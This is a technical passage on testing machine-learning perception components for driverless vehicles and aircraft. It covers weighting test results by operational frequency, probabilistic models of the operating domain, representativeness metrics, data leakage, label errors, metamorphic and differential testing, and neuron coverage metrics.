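Combinatorial tests give snow as much weight as clear weather. This helps testers find failures, but it distorts the average score. Wiesbrock demonstrates the problem with two testers who check the same classifier, which recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The first tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. The second uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so its true accuracy there is 90.7%.

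Both testers could have arrived at 90.7% by scoring cats and dogs separately and weighting the results by how common the animals are. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat{A} = \sum_k p_k \hat{a}_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of condition $k$ in use and $\hat{a}_k$ is the measured accuracy in that condition.

Suppose the emergency brake's detector finds 98% of pedestrians in clear weather but only 80% in fog, and fog makes up 1% of the situations in which it has to find a pedestrian. A random sample of 1,000 images from actual use would contain about 10 with fog, and the detector would miss the pedestrian in about two of them, too few to establish a weakness. With 500 clear images and 500 foggy ones, it would miss about 100 pedestrians in fog and the weakness would be obvious, but the average would be 89%, while the accuracy in use is 97.8%. Weighting the two scores by how often each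 condition occurs in use corrects the average without removing any fog images.

The weighting has drawbacks. It requires the frequencies $p_k$, it can't supply a score for a condition with no tests, and, as Wiesbrock notes, it changes the statistical significance of the result. Wiesbrock also argues that combinatorial results are not valid without information about how often each case occurs. That is true of a claimed accuracy rate, but a test in which the detector misses a child in fog has still found a real failure, however rare fog is.

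A system can perform well on a correctly weighted average and still perform badly for one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train may miss a person on the track in at most 1 in 100 million cases. If the two groups were equally large, a detector that missed people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million would meet this limit almost exactly. Wiesbrock therefore requires the detector to meet the limit for each group. The tester fixes the skin colour and samples all other conditions at their usual frequencies within that group.

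### A probability model of the ODD

Weighting requires the probability of every cell, and few developers have the records to calculate it. Wiesbrock proposes calculating these probabilities from simpler facts, using a model called a probabilistically extended ontology. The main example is a driverless train that has to detect obstacles.

1. List everything that may occur in the ODD, such as tracks, signals, road crossings, weather and vehicles, together with the attributes of each. This list is the ontology.
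2. Divide each attribute into classes. Visibility, for example, may be clear, dusty, very dusty or foggy. Every situation then belongs to exactly one cell, defined by its classes.
3. Enter how often each class occurs, ignoring all other attributes. Each season has a probability of 25%, and weather records supply the frequency of rain or fog.
4. State how attributes depend on each other. Some rules exclude a combination, such as snow in warm weather. Others describe a tendency, such as the rise in temperature towards midday.
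5. Let an algorithm compute a probability for every cell that preserves the frequencies from step 3 and follows the dependencies from step 4 as closely as possible.
6. Add noise where a dependency is only approximate.

As an example of step 5, suppose that the weather is cold 30% of the time and that it snows 5% of the time. If cold and snow were independent, 3.5% of all situations would have snow in warm weather. The rule against snow in warm weather moves all the snow into cold weather. The result is 5% cold with snow, 25% cold without snow and 70% warm without snow, which preserves the original frequencies of cold and snow.

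For a tendency, the modeller draws a curve $F(t)$ that gives the typical temperature $T$ at time of day $t$. The algorithm then looks for the joint distribution $p$ that minimises the average distance from the curve,

$$\min_p \sum_{t,T} |T - F(t)|\, p(t,T)$$

among all distributions with the right frequencies for time and temperature. This usually ties temperature too closely to the clock. Step 6 therefore allows classes further from the curve, with a weight that shrinks as $e^{-\beta d^2}$, where $d$ is the number of classes away and a smaller $\beta$ means more noise. The algorithm then rescales the table to restore the frequencies.

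To generate a test, the computer picks a cell at random, weighted by its probability, and then chooses values within it, such as an exact wind speed from the range that counts as strong. Testers who already have labelled images can instead assign each image to a cell and reweight the old results.

The model requires much less data collection than a full probability table. For five attributes with four values each, the table needs 1,023 independent probabilities, while the model needs only 15 for the separate frequencies, plus the dependencies between attributes. However, the frequencies of single attributes do not determine how often they occur together, so the modeller has to make assumptions about this. Errors in these assumptions matter most for rare combinations, such as dark clothing on an unlit road in fog, for which records are also scarce. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments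 with a simple example, even rough models gave significantly better results than combinatorial selection.

The frequencies must also describe the moments when the component is used. SMIRK's detector receives an image only when an object is less than four seconds away. Weather records show what share of the year's hours are foggy, but the share of the detector's images with fog could be quite different, because people may walk less and drive more slowly in fog.

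Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, treat the true distribution as unknown. They estimate it from a limited number of observations, combined with a range of prior assumptions instead of a single one. They then compare it with the test set, using among other measures the total variation distance

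$$D_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |\hat{\pi}_k - \theta_k|$$

where $\hat{\pi}_k$ is the share of category $k$ in the test set and $\theta_k$ is its share in actual use. The distance is 0.33 for Wiesbrock's first tester and 0.47 for the second. Because $\theta_k$ is uncertain, the method returns an interval for the distance, and a wide interval tells developers to collect more data from the road before they claim that a test set is representative.

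### Completeness and representativeness in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to show that their data are complete and representative. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain that complete data span the combinations in the operational design domain (ODD), while representative data follow its intended distribution. They tried to measure representativeness on 1.97 million rows of simulated aircraft encounters that they had generated for other purposes.

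They divided the altitude difference between the two aircraft into 100 intervals, and about 90% of these contained data. But most encounters lay within 500 feet, while the target distribution spread out to 2,800 feet. To compare the two, Stefani and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $P$ is the target distribution and $Q$ the distribution of the data. It is 0 if the two are identical. The altitude data scored 1.04, and Stefani and colleagues count anything from 0.5 upwards as a failure, although EASA sets no limit. They had also chosen the target from expert judgement, so the score shows only how far the data depart from an assumption. For finding failures, a concentration of aircraft at nearly the same altitude may be just what a tester wants.

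EASA's guidance also mentions the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution. Stefani and colleagues found it unusable on such large data sets because it rejects the fit over even trivial differences. For example, if two million images were split 25.1%, 25.1%, 24.9% and 24.9% over the four seasons, the test would reject the hypothesis of an even split.

MLEAP, a two-year project for EASA led by Airbus Protect and two other organisations, tried a wider range of methods. According to the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final report* (May 2024), the researchers identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and reviewed over 80 references. They tested the applicable methods first on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft,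 and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

No method that the consortium tested could isolate even a few of the factors, so experts still have to interpret the results. Some methods gave useful information about tables and images, but the experiments with speech gave none. The consortium recommends that developers use the ODD to decide in advance which data to collect, then use the trained model's behaviour to find where the data need adjusting. For the emergency brake, a developer would first collect images for every part of the ODD, then look for groups on which the detector does badly, such as half-visible pedestrians.

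### Keeping test data apart from training data

A representative test set is of little use if the detector has in effect already seen it. This problem, called leakage, occurs when information from the test data reaches the training process and makes the score too high. It happens easily with video because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If developers randomly assign 80% of the frames to training and 20% to testing, 96% of the test frames will have at least one neighbour in the training data, and the detector can do well on them by memorising.

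SMIRK's developers avoided this by using different sequences and pedestrian figures for training and testing. A random split would have put the construction worker in the training data too, and the tests would probably not have revealed that the anomaly detector rejected unfamiliar people like him. Developers can split real recordings by drive, place and person, since videos of the same street corner share a background even if taken on different days.

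Measures of combinations cannot detect leakage. If every pair in the test data also occurs in the training data, the set difference is 0, whether the test images are new or exact copies of training images. Developers have to check separately where each image came from. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles, lists independence of data sets as a separate property. EASA's guidance also has a separate item for independence, but Stefani and colleagues assumed that their data met it without checking.

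Leakage can also occur without shared images, for example when developers add fog to the training data because the test set revealed missed detections in fog. They then need new fog images to measure the improvement.

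## Deciding whether an output is correct

Once testers have run the detector on an image, they have to decide whether its output is right. For the time-to-collision code, this takes one division. But a program that computed the right answer for every image would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, which nobody has. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, which arises when no test oracle exists or using one is impractical. The problem predates trained components. For example, it is hard to check whether a search engine has found every relevant page.

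Having people label every test image takes the most work. The alternatives take less human effort per test but check less. Testers can check whether outputs for related images are consistent, compare the outputs of several models, or ignore the images and see only whether the car hit anyone.

### Human labels

The detector's rectangle will almost never match a hand-drawn one exactly, so the tester needs a tolerance. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, write it as

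$$\text{IoU}(b_1, b_2) = \frac{\text{area}(b_1 \cap b_2)}{\text{area}(b_1 \cup b_2)}$$

The intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch, and testers commonly accept a detection if its IoU with the label is at least 0.5. If a pedestrian's label is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a detection of the same size but 10 pixels too far left shares 3,000 pixels with the label. The two boxes cover 5,000 pixels together, so the IoU is 0.6. If the detection is 15 pixels too far left, the IoU falls to 0.45, and the tester records both a missed pedestrian and a false detection. For a distant pedestrian only 10 pixels wide, an error of 4 pixels is enough to bring the IoU below 0.5.

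This tolerance has little to do with braking. SMIRK gets the distance from its radar, so the car would still stop if the box were 15 pixels off. A box that cuts off the lower half of the pedestrian has an IoU of exactly 0.5 and passes, but a system that judged distance by where the feet meet the road would use that box and get the distance badly wrong.

The labels themselves also contain errors. Suppose that a test set shows 1,000 pedestrians and the annotators overlooked 100 of them, mostly small or half hidden. The detector misses 10 of the 900 labelled pedestrians and 40 of the other 100. Its measured miss rate is 10/900, or 1.1%, but its true miss rate is 5%. The 60 unlabelled pedestrians it found count as false detections. Badly placed labels make the miss rate look too high instead. If a share $q$ of the labels is so far off that a correct detection doesn't match them, a detector with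 a true miss rate of $e$ appears to have a miss rate of

$$e_{\text{measured}} = e + q(1 - e)$$

With $q$ = 3%, a true rate of 2% becomes 4.9%.

Errors on this scale occur in practice. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes. Annotators first marked every human they could find. For each box, 11 people then answered whether it showed a real human, and 11 answered what the person was doing. The researchers multiplied the share of answers that said the human was real by the share that described a pedestrian, which gave a probability that the box contained a pedestrian.

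The original data had 896 pedestrian labels. The researchers counted only boxes at least 25 pixels tall with a probability of at least 0.8, and left out regions that KITTI's makers had marked as unlabelled. They found 97 pedestrians with no label and 109 with a badly placed one, and concluded that at least 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate. "At least" is a little strong, because their counts give about 13% for pedestrians 40 pixels or taller.

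SMIRK's requirements allow one false detection per 1,000 images. In a set of 1,497 KITTI images, 97 pedestrians are unlabelled. A perfect detector would find them all, and each would be counted as a false detection, giving a rate about 65 times the limit. Testers can't verify a limit far below the error rate of their labels.

Better labels take a lot of work. Penquitt and colleagues found that drawing one box and asking 11 people a single question about it took 82 seconds of work in total. Their most careful procedure took about 229 seconds, or more than 6,000 hours for 100,000 pedestrians. The faster procedure produced low-quality relabelling, which introduced more errors than it removed.

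The same group later relabelled four well-known data sets. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), the mean average precision of a YOLO detector trained on KITTI's original labels fell from 74.7 to 26.7 on the new ones, while that of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The researchers describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable, but on KITTI the new labels moved Grounding DINO from fourth place to first. Part of the change comes from a difference in convention, because the new labels include small and distant objects that the original annotators deliberately left out. Testing in a simulator avoids most of these problems because the simulator itself sets the positions of pedestrians and other objects.

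### Metamorphic relations

A tester who doesn't know the right answer for either of two images may still know how the two answers should be related. If the tester mirrors a 752-pixel-wide image, a detection that spanned columns 100 to 140 should now span columns 612 to 652. A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 proposal by Chen and colleagues and defines a relation as a necessary property of several inputs and their outputs,

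$$R\big(x_1, \dots, x_n, f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)\big)$$

which must hold if the program $f$ is correct. Usually there are two inputs, an original $x$ and a transformed version $x' = T(x)$. The tester runs the program on both and checks the relation. Wotawa gives the example $\sin(x) = \sin(x + 2\pi)$, which exposes a faulty sine function without anyone having to know the sine of a single number.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied this to three neural networks that had placed well in a public self-driving competition. Each takes camera images and outputs a steering angle. *DeepTest* changed the brightness and contrast of the images, blurred, shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated them, and added artificial fog and rain. None of these changes should affect the steering angle much as long as the shifts and rotations are small.

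Requiring exactly the same angle would raise many false alarms, because a car can safely follow slightly different paths. Tian and colleagues therefore based the tolerance on the network's usual error. Let $\hat\theta_i$ be the human label for image $i$, $\theta_{oi}$ the network's output for the original image, and $\theta_{ti}$ its output for the transformed one. The usual error is the mean squared error on the originals,

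$$\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{oi})^2$$

and a transformed image passes if

$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \leq \lambda\,\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

A larger $\lambda$ means fewer false alarms but more overlooked failures. The tolerance can be generous. One of the networks had a mean squared error of 0.06 on a scale where 1 stands for the maximum steering angle of 25 degrees. With $\lambda$ = 5, the squared error may reach 0.3, which corresponds to an error of nearly 14 degrees. The number of reported violations depends heavily on this choice:

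| $\lambda$ | Fog | Rain | Simple changes (blur, brightness, small rotations and so on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 23,391 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 | 330 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 | 3 |

At $\lambda$ = 5 the total was 6,339, including 820 from images with several changes at once. Of the 6,339, 4,112 came from one network on foggy images, so those may well reflect a single weakness.

The formula contains $\hat\theta_i$, so DeepTest still needs a human label for each original image. It needs no new labels for the transformed images because it assumes that the original labels still apply. A test without any labels would compare $\theta_{ti}$ with $\theta_{oi}$ directly.

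Zhou and Sun (2019) tested the obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, using a relation that needs no labels. The detector uses lidar, a laser sensor that represents the surroundings as a cloud of points, and considers only a region of interest, such as the road and its junctions. Adding a few random points outside this region should not make an obstacle inside it disappear. If $O$ is the set of obstacles found in the original cloud and $O'$ the set found after the change, then $O \subseteq O'$ must hold.

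Zhou and Sun added 10, 100 or 1,000 random points to recorded point clouds, most of which had more than 100,000 points, and tested 1,000 clouds at each setting. The software reported fewer obstacles than before in 2.7%, 12.1% and 33.5% of cases, respectively. In one case, 10 extra points made a pedestrian disappear. These rates may be too low, because Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles and so missed any lost pedestrian whose disappearance was offset by a new false obstacle. However, some of the lost obstacles may have been false ones. Baidu's engineers confirmed that the error could occur and suggested further training on altered data.

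### Relations written by language models

People wrote all of these relations by hand. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses language models to derive them from 110 German and Californian traffic rules. For example, a model derived from the rule about red lights that if a red light appears beside a car approaching an intersection, the car should slow down. A second model describes a recorded driving scene, the system looks up a matching relation, and image and video generators then produce an altered version of the scene.

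Three experts agreed with about 94% of the relations. Some of the others held only under certain conditions. One relation required a car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, which makes no sense for a car already driving at 40 km/h. Another required a car to keep its current speed at a green light, even if it was standing still. Liang and colleagues deal with this by matching each relation only to scenes where it applies.

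Producing the altered scenes was harder than producing the relations. Only 41% of the German and 48% of the Californian test cases passed the system's own validity checks. Most of the rest failed because the requested change was not visible in the edited image. Test cases based on relations written by experts had the same problem, and only 50% of the German and 39% of the Californian ones passed.

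Similar work has begun on vision-language models, which take text along with images. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) tests a model that lists and counts the objects an underwater robot sees. It uses six relations, each based on a change that should leave the answer the same, such as rotating, scaling or shifting the image. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) covers models that control a robot's movements directly. It describes relation patterns, which are templates for deriving many relations. For a driving model of this type, a template might be that rewording an instruction should not change when the car brakes.

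### False alarms and false comfort

A violated relation doesn't always mean a failure, because the transformation may have changed the right answer. Shifting an image can push an object out of the frame, which lowers the correct object count. Rotating a road image by 30 degrees makes the correct steering angle less obvious. Tian and colleagues therefore counted a simple transformation only if the network's average error on the transformed images stayed close to its error on the originals. This filter removes transformations that change the right answer, but it also removes any that expose a severe weakness in the network.

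The altered image may also be unrealistic, or contain more changes than the tester intended. When Lindvall and colleagues tested a simulated drone, they rotated everything in its surroundings except the sun. A shadow then fell on the landing pad, and the drone had trouble landing. The relation wrongly assumed that the two scenes were equivalent, but the test still found a real weakness in the drone's vision. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) accepts only generated images that meet every condition of the ODD. For fog, testers could also use the limits based on human eyesight that Hu and colleagues measured, since an image is a poor basis for a relation if people can't see the pedestrian in it either.

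Measured false-alarm rates differ widely. Tian and colleagues judged 130 (2%) of their 6,339 reports to be false alarms, and 8% for the simple changes alone. They were judging their own tool, however, and call the check subjective.

Liang and colleagues asked 15 licensed drivers about 118 pairs of scenes. In 29.3% of cases, a metamorphic relation was violated and the drivers also saw a problem. In 14.8%, the relation was violated but the drivers saw no problem, and in 19%, the drivers saw a problem but the relation held. A third of the reported violations (14.8 out of 44.1) were therefore false alarms, and 39% of the problems the drivers saw went undetected. In one false alarm, the car kept its speed after the system had added snow, which drivers thought reasonable. In one missed problem, the car slowed down for a red light, which satisfied the relation, but it didn't stop. The drivers often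 disagreed with each other, so their verdicts are an uncertain standard too.

A passing metamorphic test shows only that the two outputs are consistent. A detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies every relation in which the output should stay the same. More realistically, a detector that misses children both in clear weather and in fog passes a test that adds fog to a clear image. Wotawa also warns that a system may satisfy some relations easily, in which case checking them tests only a fraction of what it does. Metamorphic tests can therefore supplement a set of labelled images but not replace it.

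### Comparing several models

Another way to test without labels is differential testing, in which testers run several programs on the same input and look for disagreements. If two detectors disagree about whether an image shows a pedestrian, at least one of them is wrong, and a person needs to check only the disputed images. DeepXplore, an early tool for testing neural networks, automatically searches for inputs that cause disagreements.

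If all the models make the same mistake, nothing shows. Nagao and Machida give the example of two detectors that look at a picture of a person, a bike and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bike, and neither finds the dog. Let $O$ be the set of objects and $E_i$ the set that model $i$ gets wrong. For a single image, their two measures are

$$\text{Cov} = 1 - \frac{|\bigcap_i E_i|}{|O|}, \qquad \text{Cer} = 1 - \frac{|\bigcup_i E_i|}{|O|}$$

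Cov is the share of objects that at least one model gets right, here 2/3, and Cer is the share that all models get right, here 1/3. The difference between them is the share on which the models disagree, and comparing the models can reveal only these disagreements. In this example, it reveals the one about the bike, but the missed dog passes as correct because no model detects it.

How many errors a comparison reveals therefore depends on whether the models fail independently. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 0.25% of pedestrians, and the comparison reveals 95% of each detector's misses. If half of their misses are shared, both miss the same 2.5%, and the comparison reveals only half of each detector's misses.

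Software engineers argued about this assumption long before neural networks became common. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Some engineers also proposed using two versions as an oracle by running both on a huge number of tests and assuming the output is correct whenever they agree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption.

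Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was admitted. The researchers then ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared the results with a carefully checked reference program. The versions were very good, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. If $p_i$ is the failure rate of version $i$ and failures are independent, the probability that two or more versions fail on the same input is

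$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i}(1 - p_j)$$

This predicts about 126 such inputs in a million, but there were 1,255, and on two of them eight versions failed together. The programmers had made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts, though they had not copied from each other and shared failures occurred across the two universities. Four of them, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which rounding errors make false in some borderline cases.

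Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, but the average group would have failed less than once if failures had been independent. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. The rest failed about 416 times each on average, no better than the average single program.

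Developers often train object detectors on the same public data, with the same labelling conventions and gaps, so whatever is missing from the data is likely to cause errors in all of them. Small, dark or half-hidden pedestrians are also hard for any network to detect. Giving the detectors different inputs may help, but *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found in preliminary experiments that errors cannot be assumed to be independent even when networks receive images of the same object from different directions. Agreement between detectors is therefore weak evidence that they are right, especially on unusual images, where testers most need an oracle.

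### The physical outcome

In a closed-loop test, the tester can check whether the car hit a pedestrian instead of deciding what each image shows. Wotawa recommends time to collision as an automatic oracle for driving functions. A value of zero means a crash, and a small positive value means the car came too close. In one study Wotawa describes, 319 generated tests of an emergency brake led to nine crashes and 30 critical cases. In one crash, the car had braked for a vehicle ahead, and a first pedestrian had crossed safely from the left. The system then overlooked a second pedestrian coming from the right.

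An oracle that checks how close a simulated car comes to hitting someone needs no labels and measures what people care about, provided that the simulator is realistic enough. Someone still has to decide how close is too close, and a car that brakes all the time would do well under a rule that only considers collisions. To catch ghost braking, where the car brakes for no reason, a tester can repeat the same simulation with the brake disabled. If the car still doesn't come close to hitting anyone, the braking was unnecessary.

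A test can also pass even though the detector performed badly. With the braking figures used earlier, a car at 30 km/h stops within about 8.5 m. If the detector doesn't recognise the pedestrian until 12 m away, the car still stops in time and the test passes. At 50 km/h the car needs 19 m, so the same late detection would end in a collision unless the pedestrian stepped out of the way. Testers who record the distance at first detection as well as the outcome will notice the problem in the slower test.

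## Measuring coverage in code and in neural networks

Testers who have images and a way to judge the outputs still need an adequacy criterion, a rule for deciding when they have tested enough. One such criterion counts combinations of ODD conditions, but it does not measure what happens inside the detector. For ordinary code, engineers also record which parts of the program their tests have run. Since 2017, researchers have looked for an equivalent for neural networks.

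### Statements, decisions and conditions

Suppose the last step in the brake's code is a rule to brake if the detector reports a pedestrian and the anomaly detector accepts the image. The rule has two conditions, so there are four possible tests.

| Test | Pedestrian reported | Image accepted | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | brake |
| 2 | yes | no | do not brake |
| 3 | no | yes | do not brake |
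| 4 | no | no | do not brake |

Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that at least one test runs. Test 1 alone achieves 100%, because it reaches the brake command. Decision coverage, essentially the branch coverage described earlier, also requires a test in which the rule as a whole is false, so tests 1 and 4 are enough. But if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", both tests would still pass.

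Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation standards require for the most critical software, would catch this mistake. Under MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the result on its own. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the image is accepted, and tests 1 and 3 only in whether a pedestrian is reported, so tests 1, 2 and 3 achieve MC/DC. If the code used "or", the car would brake in tests 2 and 3, revealing the error. A rule with ten conditions has 1,024 possible tests, but MC/DC typically needs only 11.

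An engineer who finds an uncovered line can read it, work out what it is for, and write a test for it. Coverage cannot reveal missing code, such as a forgotten plausibility rule.

### From code coverage to neuron coverage

The code that runs a network contains few decisions. For each layer, it multiplies the inputs by the parameters, adds up the results and usually replaces negative sums with zero. Processing almost any image runs all of this code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured this in *DeepXplore* on 15 networks for recognising digits and objects, steering a car and detecting malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code for all 15 networks, and one input was enough for most of them. Code coverage is still useful for the image preparation and the braking rules, but it gives almost no information about how thoroughly the tests have exercised the detector.

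Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a single unit of a layer, which combines its inputs into one output number. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of tests and $t$ a chosen threshold, then

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats this measure, neuron coverage, as the counterpart of statement coverage.

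Consider a tiny network with two inputs between 0 (black) and 1 (white): the brightness $a$ of a figure and the brightness $b$ of the background. It should report a pedestrian if the two differ by more than 0.2. Its three neurons compute

$$h_1 = \max(0, a-b), \quad h_2 = \max(0, b-a), \quad h_3 = \max(0, a+b-1.5)$$

and it reports a pedestrian if the score $h_1 + h_2 - h_3$ is above 0.2.

| Test | $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Score | Output |
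|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale figure, dark background | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | pedestrian |
| Dark figure, pale background | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | pedestrian |
| No contrast, bright scene | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | nothing |

With a threshold of 0, the first test covers one of the three neurons, the second raises coverage to two, and the third to all three. All three outputs are correct. Despite full neuron coverage, the tests don't reveal that the network misses a pedestrian who appears as a white figure ($a$ = 1.0) on a pale background ($b$ = 0.7). For that input, $h_1$ is 0.3 and $h_3$ is 0.2, so the score is only 0.1.

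In the experiment with ten inputs, neuron coverage never exceeded 33.1%. It was between 2.5% and 3.9% for the three steering networks and at most 1.5% for the object classifiers. These figures depend on the threshold, which Pei and colleagues set at 0.75 after scaling outputs to between 0 and 1. The full test set of 10,000 digit images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of neurons, depending on the network, while the full test set of malware files covered 100%.

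### How DeepXplore generates tests

DeepXplore searches for images that activate new neurons and also cause networks to disagree, so it needs several networks trained for the same task. It starts from an unlabelled image that all of them place in the same class $c$. It then chooses one network $j$ and one neuron $n$ that no test has activated so far, and changes the image to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

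Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the confidence of network $k$ that image $x$ belongs to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$. The first two terms push network $j$ away from the shared prediction while keeping the other networks on it. The last term pushes the neuron's output towards its threshold, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms.

To decide how to change the image, DeepXplore computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on this sum. The mathematics is similar to that used in training, except that DeepXplore adjusts the image instead of the parameters. To keep the results realistic, Pei and colleagues limited the changes to brightening or darkening the whole image, covering one small rectangle, or adding tiny black patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

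From 2,000 starting images, the tool found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each steering network. In one case, a network correctly steered left on the original image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

### Finer measures of network coverage

Neuron coverage records only whether a neuron's output has exceeded a threshold. In DeepGauge, Ma and colleagues (2018) also used the size of the output. They record the lowest and highest output of each neuron during training and divide this range into $k$ equal sections, $S_1^n$ to $S_k^n$. The k-multisection coverage is the share of all sections that the tests reach:

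$$\text{KMNC}(T) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{i : \text{out}(n,x) \in S_i^n \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{k\,|N|}$$

Suppose that during training, $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the tiny network ranged from 0 to 0.6 and $h_3$ from 0 to 0.3. With $k$ = 3, the three tests reach the lowest and highest sections of each neuron, six of the nine in total. Brightness pairs of (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.83, 0.83) cover the remaining three. The network handles all of these pairs correctly, so tests with full multisection coverage can still miss the failure with the white figure.

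Boundary coverage looks for outputs outside the training range. If $U$ is the set of neurons that some test pushes above their highest training value, and $L$ the set that some test pushes below their lowest, then

$$\text{NBC}(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2|N|}$$

A neuron that replaces negative sums with zero often has 0 as its lowest value in training, and no test can push it lower. If all neurons are like this, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%. Strong activation coverage avoids this problem by counting only $U$, the neurons that exceed their highest training value in at least one test. Top-k coverage counts the neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one test. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, provide a tool that computes all of these metrics and try it on networks including TaxiNet,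 which estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images.

The tool also measures an adaptation of MC/DC. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one version, sign-sign coverage, which is defined on pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two tests cover a pair if the first neuron switches on or off between them, no other neuron in its layer does, and the second neuron switches too. In the tiny network, the inputs (0.8, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.8) cover the pair of $h_3$ and the output. Both outputs are again correct, so these tests don't reveal the failure either.

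According to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), the computation needed to check every pair of tests against every pair of neurons grows as $|S|(|S|-1)m^2$ for $|S|$ tests and $m$ neurons. Pei and colleagues counted 94,059 neurons in ResNet50, so checking 10,000 tests on that network would take about 10¹⁸ steps.

Other criteria consider a whole layer at a time. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists several, including one that applies *t*-way combinatorial testing to the neurons in a layer. Surprise adequacy compares a test with the training data. Let $a(x)$ be the list of neuron outputs for input $x$, $x_1$ the training example of the same class with the most similar outputs, and $x_2$ the example from another class closest to $x_1$. One version is

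$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert a(x) - a(x_1) \rVert}{\lVert a(x_1) - a(x_2) \rVert}$$

A high value means that the network processes the input differently from any input in its training data. To measure coverage, testers divide the range of possible values into intervals and count how many the tests reach.

### Does higher coverage mean better testing?

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compares coverage with robustness, a network's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters the input. The researchers trained 25 networks on images of digits or small objects. They attacked each network with three methods that search for small, harmful changes to the input, then retrained it separately on the results of each attack. This gave them 100 networks in total, including the original 25.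 The experiment took more than 6,100 hours on graphics processors.

For each network, they computed eight coverage scores and several robustness scores, including CLEVER, which estimates how small a change can alter the network's answer. They compared the scores using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if they are opposite. The correlation between neuron coverage and CLEVER was between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. Strong activation coverage was the only coverage score with a positive correlation, which was weak and appeared only for the object images. Networks whose coverage rose most after retraining did not gain more robustness than the others.

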